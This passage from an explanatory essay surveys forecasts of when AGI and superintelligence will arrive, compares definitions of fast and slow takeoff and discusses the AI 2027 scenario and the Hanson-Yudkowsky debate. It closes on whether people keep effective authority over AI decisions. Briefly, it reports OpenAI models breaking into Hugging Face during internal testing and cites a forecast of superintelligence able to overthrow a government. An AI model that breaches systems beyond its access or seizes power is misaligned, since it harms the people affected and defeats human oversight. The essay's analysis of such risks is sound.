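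The two are not entirely separate, because AI may need the outside world to improve. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, where superintelligence develops in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, where research and practical use advance each other. Isolation matters little for mathematics, programming and much of AI research, because a computer can check the results, though experiments still need compute. But superintelligence also has to cover fields such as medicine, law and engineering, where much of what experts know is unwritten. AI might have to learn it by working alongside them, one hospital or firm at a time. In biology and medicine, it would also have to wait for experiments, and clinical trials for a drug can take 10 to 15 years.

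Slow adoption would also slow research inside the laboratories if it disappointed the investors who pay for most of the new chips, because the hundredfold growth in computing would then not happen.

By contrast, AI can cause harm before people adopt it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in an internal test, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it. Jones points out that the weak links that hold back the gains from AI may also bring its dangers forward. AI has to strengthen almost every link in the chain to make an economy grow faster, but someone using it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory would need to break only one.

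## How soon: what the forecasts say and what they measure

As of the end of 2026, published forecasts of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive range from 2027 to after 2050. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because the forecasts are for different events.

### Which event the date refers to

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, divides the route to superintelligence into milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the first, the Automated Coder, as AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A company reaches the next, the Superhuman AI Researcher, when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. After that comes Top-Expert-Dominating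 AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually every task and is therefore close to superintelligence.

The first two milestones are easier to reach than they sound, because they compare AI with people working without it. A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher and still get better results by keeping some of its staff.

Definitions of AGI vary even more. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks people typically can (Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). His co-founder Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity (The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"*, 2026), a test almost every human would fail.

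The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Because the system must be on sale, a superintelligence that a company kept to itself would not count. The institute asks its panel members when most of them will agree that a system that meets this definition exists.

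Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade that prediction in a year's time. The report grades its predictions every year, and it counted two of last year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

### The current forecasts

Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, the earliest estimate in his group. All the forecasters in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) now think one will probably arrive in 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind within three months.

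Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his estimate in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Kokotajlo and Erdil, who is now at Google DeepMind, compared theirs in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The February figures for Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, come from *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*.

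| Forecaster | Event | Date and chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if development does not slow | About 1 in 3 within a year | Patel |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody deliberately slows down | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
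| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | Over 50%, provisionally 65%, before 2028 | Digg |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 | Patel |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | Two to three years from October 2026 | The Free Press Journal |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | Patel |
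| Metaculus users | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | Patel |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI as a commercial product | 50% by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Gary Marcus | Superintelligence | Most likely not this decade | Marcus |
| John Quiggin | Superhuman AI | About 20 years away | Quiggin |

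Quiggin's figure is partly a joke about fusion power, which has been predicted to be 20 years away for decades. The Metaculus figures come second-hand from the scorecard, which also gives the median from a well-known survey of AI researchers as 2040 instead of 2047. Still, the Metaculus figures fit the wider pattern, since Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s.

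The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which its experts gave an 80 per cent chance. On the same assumption, they gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving before 2040. The overall chance is therefore about 20 per cent by 2040 and does not reach 50 per cent until roughly 2057. These overall figures treat the panel's median answers as if one person had given them all. The panel answered in April and May, before OpenAI's mathematical papers and METR's assessment.

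Many of the earliest dates are also conditional. Christiano and the AI Futures Project assume that nobody slows AI development, though both want the companies to slow it. If the companies agreed to a pause and 2027 passed without the predicted advances, we would learn little about whether the forecasts had been right.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

The simplest method is to extend a trend, and Lifland and colleagues extended several. Projecting from the productivity gains that people at AI companies report for themselves gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2028. Using Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI has automated gives late 2027. Using recent gains in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, gives July or September 2027. These dates are close together, but the methods share a good deal of recent evidence, so their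 agreement is less convincing than it would be if the measurements were independent.

It is also hard to know what level a trend must reach before AI has the ability being forecast. The AI Futures Project explicitly models the feedback between AI and AI research, and the original version of its model used METR's time horizon to estimate when AI could take over programming. Lifland and colleagues call this a huge weakness because it is unclear what time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be.

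In August they added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, if AI makes engineers twice as fast today and the remainder doubles every six months, uplift goes from 2 to 3, 5, 9 and 17 over two years. Someone still has to decide how much uplift amounts to an Automated Coder, but uplift is easier to think about than a time horizon.

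If METR is right, the model's forecasts were much too cautious. METR's figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, since the pace has doubled and would have risen about 1.2-fold anyway. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

In response, the group kept the model but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when the futures also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because this implies slower growth than was typical of futures that matched only the November figure.

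This is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is sound, but the model gave this result a probability of less than 4 per cent, which is a reason to doubt the model. Filtering keeps the few simulations that were extreme enough, along with whatever assumptions made the rest wrong. It also depends heavily on one uncertain number, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but could not reach a firm conclusion. Their final forecasts are judgements that take all the methods into account, and February 2027 is earlier than the date from any of the simple extrapolations.

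Mowshowitz read the same evidence and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting because they ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace.

Asking many researchers for a date avoids these modelling problems, but their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation, described in the question as all occupations becoming fully automatable.

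That 69-year gap makes no sense if we take both answers literally. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could already do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time it takes to deploy a technology, but "automatable" refers to what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Perhaps researchers think of benchmarks when they read "task" and of nurses and plumbers when they read "occupation". Even with the same definition, asking the question differently can move the median by 10 to 15 years.

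AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), run in October 2023, used nearly the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In a single year, the median date for AI outperforming people at every task had moved 13 years earlier, and the median for automating every occupation had moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts that can shift this much in a year are too unstable to rely on heavily. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That result shows how worried they are but doesn't indicate when they expect AGI.

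Most forecasters ultimately rely on judgement. Kokotajlo and Erdil know the same facts, and Erdil says that their main difference is how much they believe in a software intelligence explosion. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that one would continue for many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated soon, and thinks that weaknesses such as needing too much data will then disappear fairly quickly. They disagree about whether returns to research will stay high enough to sustain such an explosion, an old question that forecasters have not answered with surveys or trend lines.

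### How well such forecasts have done

Good expected someone to build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger of people and machines, have not passed either. His 2029 date looked extreme in 2005, but it is now later than the dates Legg and Kokotajlo favour.

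Recent forecasts are more informative because many can now be checked against measurements. Most of the outcomes in the table come from Todd. The two *AI 2027* forecasts are from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
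| AI solves a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 (superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting world events) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
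| The leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 (*AI 2027*) | October 2025 |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most of his panel, but his benchmark forecasts were still far too low. He had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, and Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

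The enthusiasts' errors are mostly about timing. By February 2026, the measurable parts of *AI 2027* were happening at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate that Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger marks as wrong. Anthropic itself, an unusually favourable case, reached that level later. It reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's own code in September 2026.

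Forecasts of technical progress have also done better than forecasts of how the world would react to it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisited a scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw text predictors becoming chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, and then agents, but his predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. So a forecaster's good record on benchmarks should count for more when they predict the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher than when they predict the full automation of work.

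Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. The economists, AI company staff and skilled forecasters surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) expect substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only about 2.5 per cent a year.

Many forecasters have repeatedly moved their dates earlier, which suggests that they are revising too slowly, since someone who expects to bring a date forward next year should bring it forward now. Erdil, for example, did not. In a 2025 conversation for Epoch AI, he put AI able to do any remote job about 30 years away, having earlier said 40. But a run of revisions in one direction can also be bad luck, and it does not guarantee that the next one will go the same way. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has moved in both directions.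 It spent 2025 pushing its dates back, but his median for the Automated Coder then moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

None of these forecasters has a record of predicting superintelligence, because it has never existed. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few forecasts in the field have been settled to tell whose probabilities are reliable. The best available substitute is accuracy in forecasting benchmark results, which favours the forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, but someone could forecast every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about what the scores lead to.

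### Who gains from which date

AI companies have an interest in early dates, which help them raise money and recruit staff. A commentator known for doubting AI also has a reason not to concede that superhuman AI is close, and campaigners for a pause have a stronger case if the danger is near. In its November update, the AI Futures Project gives its dates and then immediately turns to the urgency of slowing down.

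These interests explain less than one might expect. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board but wants the leading laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets from theft. Erdil works for one of those laboratories and gives some of the latest dates, though he also thinks it is too early to pause, a position that favors his employer. By Todd's scoring, the forecasts of company leaders, who have the most to gain from hype, were only slightly too early over the past 18 months, while those of disinterested superforecasters were much too late. Leaders also see unreleased models, which probably offset some of their bias. It makes more sense to judge all these forecasters by their past forecasts than by their motives.

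### A late median and an early chance

A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it can differ from the year the forecaster thinks most likely. If a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 1 per cent in each of the next 55 years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2034. Newspapers could fairly report either date. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

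Erdil's forecast has the same shape. He gives a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a 50 per cent chance of full automation by 2040. If an early explosion would bring full automation well before 2040, then the chance of full automation by 2040 without one is only about 38 per cent (30 of the remaining 80 percentage points). His median of 2040 therefore describes neither case. With an early explosion, full automation comes within a few years, and without one it probably comes after 2040.

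Even the 2023 survey, which people often quote for its reassuring median of 2047, included a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

"Superintelligence is not imminent" can mean that it will not arrive by the end of 2031, or only that it probably won't. Erdil's estimate supports the second claim and contradicts the first. He told Patel that the chance of a software intelligence explosion is 10 to 20 per cent over three years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, that would be about 16 to 31 per cent by the end of 2031, not counting slower routes to superintelligence. People do not normally call a danger of that size remote, since even the low end is close to the chance of rolling a six on a die.

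Marcus's "most likely not this decade" is compatible with a chance of 2 per cent or of 40 per cent, which would call for very different preparations. The strongest support for a very low figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose answers imply less than 20 per cent for AGI by 2031. But they used a demanding commercial definition of AGI and answered before the year's most surprising months. They also expected AI's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

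Forecasts of an early arrival have the opposite weakness. Kokotajlo's "above 50 per cent" is consistent with a nearly 50 per cent chance that no intelligence explosion happens before 2029, and it comes from methods that extrapolate a few months of unusually fast progress at one company. He and Erdil agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that on either figure the world needs a plan it does not have. A forecaster can still reasonably say that superintelligence will probably not arrive by the end of 2031, but the forecasting errors of the past two years make 95 per cent confidence hard to justify.

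## How abruptly: what fast and slow takeoff mean

Forecasters who agree on a date for superintelligence can still disagree about how suddenly it will come. Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". A "fast" takeoff can mean that the passage takes little time, that progress jumps, that one developer pulls far ahead of the rest, or that people outside the AI companies don't see it coming. Raemon writes in *‘Slow’ takeoff is a terrible term for ‘maybe even faster takeoff, actually’* of having long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time, when the people using the term often meant a smoother one.

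Smooth progress can be very quick. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The post discusses Tom Davidson's forecast, in which AI takes about three years to go from doing 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and is significantly superhuman within another year. Progress can also be sudden at one point but slow overall. One discovery might lift AI to the human level overnight, and the rest of the way might then take 30 years because every further step needed new chip factories.

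Whether one developer pulls ahead depends on how quickly the others can copy it. Suppose two companies are two months apart. At today's pace, their customers would hardly notice the difference. If research at both then runs 50 times as fast, a two-month lead equals more than eight years of research at today's pace. But if the follower can copy each advance within a day, the lead is only 50 days of research at today's pace.

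Outsiders may see a jump where insiders saw steady progress. If a company's models improve a little every week but it releases nothing for a year, the public then sees a year of progress in one day. The summary of AI 2027, the scenario by Kokotajlo's group, says the public is already months behind the companies' internal models, and that a lag of months will mean a huge gap in capability once AI automates research. Sarma and colleagues think the laboratories are best placed to measure how much of their research is done by AI, and that outsiders would do far worse if they had to infer it from indirect signals.

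### Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions

Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration alone. According to AI Impacts, he defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. Most forecasts that people now call alarmingly fast are moderate on this scale.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Such a takeoff would still be faster than anything in history. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 per cent a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3 per cent a year and takes 23 years to double. Even China's economy, at its fastest, took about seven years to double.

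The definition distinguishes slow from fast takeoff by whether growth speeds up noticeably before it becomes extreme, and in the past it usually has. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found candidates only between about 10,000 BC and 3,000 BC, for which the figures are very rough. The Industrial Revolution was gradual by this test.

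Christiano expects the same of AI because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He thinks someone will therefore probably build a slightly worse AGI first, and that it would already transform the world. The usual objection is that a slightly worse version may be almost useless, since chimpanzees have brains rather like ours but almost no technology. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI companies are, so they are unlikely to miss such a large gain when it is only a small step away. This is a good answer for abilities that companies can measure and sell, but a weaker one for an ability that nobody knows how to test until it appears.

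Measuring takeoff by world output also has a flaw, described in *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. AI could improve steadily for years while it was too small a part of the economy to affect the total. In the made-up example below, the AI-driven part of the economy starts at 1 per cent of the total and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year.

| Year | AI-driven output | Everything else | Total | Growth in the year |
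|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | |
| 1 | 4 | 102 | 106 | 6% |
| 2 | 16 | 105 | 121 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 | 108 | 172 | 42% |
| 4 | 256 | 111 | 367 | 113% |

The AI sector grows at the same rate throughout, without any jump. But total output more than doubles in year 4, after growing by less than 80 per cent over the previous four years, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

World output has not begun to accelerate, so a slow takeoff in this sense has yet to start and would take years. That is hard to reconcile with Christiano's current estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If superintelligence came that soon, a four-year doubling of output could precede a one-year doubling only if the economy responded slowly.

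### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Christiano took over the gradualist side of this argument from the economist Robin Hanson, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated it on a shared blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges.

Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would make growth extremely fast, but disagreed about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself within weeks or hours until it was "way the hell smarter than anything else around", perhaps as a "brain in a box in a basement". Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up, with many AIs and firms trading and no single one able to do all the work.

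Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that seeks investment. It plans to develop tools that improve its own toolmaking, keep the improvements secret, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 he saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

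Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. He focused on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own design. A better computer mouse doesn't change the engineer's brain, but an AI that improves its own algorithms changes the system that will make the next improvement.

The 2023 review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched about 700 pages of the debate for predictions that later events could test. The table lists the clearest ones, with their apparent outcomes as of the end of 2026.

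| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | No |
| Which comes first, AI or simulated human brains? | AI | Simulated brains, by a small margin | AI |
| Can AI projects easily use each other's advances? | No, because their designs differ too much | Yes, because designs will converge | Yes |
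| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on compute? | Algorithms | Compute and accumulated knowledge | Both, but very little happened without enormous compute |
| How many insights are missing? | About ten, perhaps only one or two | Many small ones | Mostly many small ones |

The review gives Hanson a slight advantage overall, and he did better on the questions most relevant to whether a single project could pull far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996. The leading models instead need vast data centres. Nearly all of them are transformers, so a trick that improves one usually improves the others. Reasoning models are probably the best example since then of a single large insight, and rival companies had their own within months. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that AI had become much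 more capable through scale alone, without the self-improvement he had told Hanson would be necessary.

Hanson was right about how AI would develop, but he badly underestimated how much would come of it. In Patel's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Kokotajlo recalled that Hanson had bet on AI earning less than $1 billion in revenue by about 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI alone had annualized revenue of about $20 billion.

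The central question is still open because it concerns what happens once AI can do the work of its own designers. Self-improvement has begun in a mild form, at several large companies at once. That looks more like what Hanson described, but Yudkowsky claimed only that something drastic would happen after AI could do its designers' work, not that progress up to that point would be sudden everywhere.

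### Crossing the human range in chess and Go

Yudkowsky has also argued that the gap between a dull person and a brilliant one is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so AI should cross it almost at once. Board games are a convenient test of this, because people of every skill level play them and their results are recorded.

In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the first to win a tournament chess game against a person. Its Elo rating was roughly 1,500, about the level of an ordinary club player. In 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800. Machines took 30 years to get from amateur to champion, gaining a little over 40 points a year on average.

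Go took longer. A program by Albert Zobrist beat a complete beginner in 1968, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, in 2016. For most of that time, programs were weaker than professionals. In 2012 the program Zen still needed a four-stone head start to beat the professional Masaki Takemiya, so getting from that level to beating Lee took only about four years.

In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games. After three days of training, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a well-designed system can surpass centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. Language models have since given his view some support, because they learn from much of what people have written. But companies now train them further on tasks that a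 program can grade, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned.

The three days are how long one system took to learn, and the 48 years are how long people took to find out how to build it. A fast takeoff requires AI to shorten the research time, and the games provide no evidence about that, since people did all the research. They are evidence against the idea that the human range is too narrow to notice. But far more money and compute now go into AI than ever went into chess programs. In 2023, GPT-4 did worse than most of the teenagers who sat the AMC 10, an American school mathematics contest, and less than four years later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

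If general ability follows the same pattern, AI will cross the human range at a different time for each skill. It is already better than the best people at some kinds of mathematics and worse than an ordinary employee at learning a job. Reaching "human-level AI" would then take a period of years rather than happen at a single moment, so it would be hard to say when a takeoff starts. The last weaknesses could also disappear quickly, as in Go, after seeming hard to fix for a long time.

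### *AI 2027* step by step

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed account of a takeoff. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and uses a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up the company's research. A multiplier of 1.5 means a week of research with AI's help improves the algorithms as much as a week and a half without it. The later multipliers in the table come from the scenario's summary.

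| Date in the scenario | What happens | Multiplier | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Unreliable personal agents appear, while coding agents start to change programming | | Correct |
| Early 2026 | AI takes over much routine coding | 1.5 | Broadly correct |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to merge its AI research around one company | | No sign of it by August |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and junior programmers struggle | 1.9 | Multiplier plausible, effect on jobs small |
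| January 2027 | A model triples the pace of research, and OpenBrain keeps it from the public | 3 | Not yet due |
| February 2027 | China steals that model | | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | AI outperforms the best human programmers | 4 | Not yet due |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute | 10 | Not yet due |
| August 2027 | AI outperforms the best human AI researchers | 25 | Not yet due |
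| November 2027 | AI is vastly better than any human AI researcher | 250 | Not yet due |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000 | Not yet due |

The multiplier stays low at first. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast. Programming no longer limits the research, but the company still has to wait for experiments, and AI is still poor at choosing which ones to run. Faster algorithmic progress also doesn't increase the supply of chips, which accounts for about half of normal progress, so a multiplier of 10 in June makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

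High multipliers cannot last long either. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a field in which human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years. At 100 times the normal pace, AI would run out after 18 to 37 days. The scenario therefore reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027 only if there is enough left to discover. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that progress in 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than they described, so that year's events might take ten weeks or five years.

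In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, depending on the measure. The speed-up of research was then one of the measures furthest behind, but METR's later assessment of Anthropic brings it close to the prediction. If compute supplies half of normal progress and hasn't sped up, METR's central figures imply a research multiplier of about 2.1. The same calculation gives 1.4 to 2.8 across the range that METR would find unsurprising.

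Revenue is also on course to match the scenario, in which the leading company reaches $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July, so the larger had at least $50 billion by then. AI is ahead of the scenario in one respect, since GPT-6 Astra is very good at video games it has never played and the scenario's 2026 model is bad at them.

The scenario's wrong predictions are mostly about politics and competition. OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. By August, China had not pooled its companies' research, as far as Lifland and colleagues could tell, and OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached the level of security OpenBrain has in the scenario. Their biggest error was overestimating public attention to AI, at least as measured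 by the survey they had chosen.

The scenario's good record so far is only modest evidence for its 2027 predictions. Its writers said they had based the part up to the end of 2026 largely on existing trends, and that the effects of AI on AI research would make everything after that much harder to predict. Someone who expected steady progress and no explosion could have made most of the same correct predictions, and the steps that would distinguish the two views begin next month.

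Lifland and colleagues have made their model of takeoff somewhat slower. It used to apply each software improvement immediately, but now allows for the time needed to train a new model. One of them, Brendan Halstead, gives a 25 per cent chance that unknown delays will keep the automation of coding and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything at least six months apart. But Lifland thinks the model predicts too slow a takeoff, mainly because it leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

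### Explosive growth without a research explosion

In *AI 2027*, the economy changes most after AI has taken over AI research. Erdil and his former colleague Tamay Besiroglu have argued for nearly the opposite order. They expect AI to transform the economy by doing ordinary work of every kind, of which research is only a small part. On Patel's podcast in 2025, Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines did become much more powerful, but so much else changed that power alone explains little.

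Growth could still become explosive, because firms could build more workers once the workers are machines. Suppose a machine worker, including its chips, power supply and robot body, costs $100,000 and adds $50,000 a year to output. If its owners spend 60 per cent of that on more machine workers, the workforce grows by 30 per cent a year and doubles in under three years, even if the machines get no cleverer. Today, a country that saves more soon has more equipment than its people can use, and growth slows. Machine workers would remove that limit, at least until land, energy or raw materials ran short.

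This takeoff would be slow or at most moderate by Bostrom's definition, and probably slow by Christiano's. No single company could carry it out, and everyone would notice it, because factories, power stations and robots would spread for years before machines surpassed people at everything. Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that research could get far ahead of this expansion. AI had improved along with the supply of chips and data, and they expected it to keep needing more of both, including data that comes only from using AI in real jobs.

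The events of 2026 partly fit their picture. AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, and better models still depend on more compute. But AI's greatest successes have been in mathematics and programming, and it has had little effect on the rest of the economy. It has also sped up AI research well before automating most ordinary work, which is closer to Kokotajlo's order of events.

Erdil has moved somewhat in the same direction, and his dates are earlier than they were in 2025. He still mainly expects broad automation, but he no longer treats the faster route, an intelligence explosion, as remote, and now gives it about a one-in-five chance of happening before 2029.

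## What it means for people still to make the decisions

A takeoff, whether fast or slow, changes what machines can do, but it does not settle who is in charge, because a machine's authority often doesn't match its ability. Chess engines have been stronger than every human player for about twenty years, but they have no power over anyone. American health systems, meanwhile, use much simpler programs to help choose which patients get extra care. By industry estimates, programs of this kind assess about 200 million people a year, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how doctors reason with AI.

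It therefore makes sense to define the transition period as the time in which AI does a growing share of intellectual work while people still make the important decisions. This period could end before superintelligence arrives, if people handed those decisions to mediocre systems, or continue long afterwards, if people could still turn down the advice of far more intelligent machines.

### Formal and effective authority

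Formal authority is the right to sign a decision, while effective authority is the power to understand it, refuse it and reverse it. A constitutional monarch who signs every bill parliament passes has formal authority but almost no effective authority. An official who approves 200 computer recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and may be in a similar position.

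Four questions help to show how much effective authority people have:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who understands the proposal well enough to know what it would do and what the alternatives are?
3. Who can refuse it, at a price they can afford?
4. Who can reverse it after it takes effect?

People can understand a proposal they could not have produced. Patients keep authority over surgeons who know far more than they do, because they can ask about the risks, get a second opinion and refuse the operation. Mathematicians could rely on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they fully understood it if a separate program had checked every step. People can therefore keep effective authority over something cleverer than they are, provided that checking its proposals takes less effort than doing the work themselves.

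| Case | Sets the goal | Understands the proposal | Can refuse | Can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reading scans with AI | The screening programme and the software's designers | The radiologist, by looking at the marked area | The radiologist | Easy after a false alarm, often too late after a missed cancer |
| Engineer reviewing AI-written code | The engineer or a manager | The engineer, given time to read it | The engineer | Usually easy, unless the code has leaked or destroyed data |
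| Voter asking a chatbot | The voter | The voter, as far as they can check the answer | The voter | Not until the next election |
| Official approving an automated recommendation | Often the software's designers | Sometimes nobody in the office | The official, on paper | Depends on appeals |

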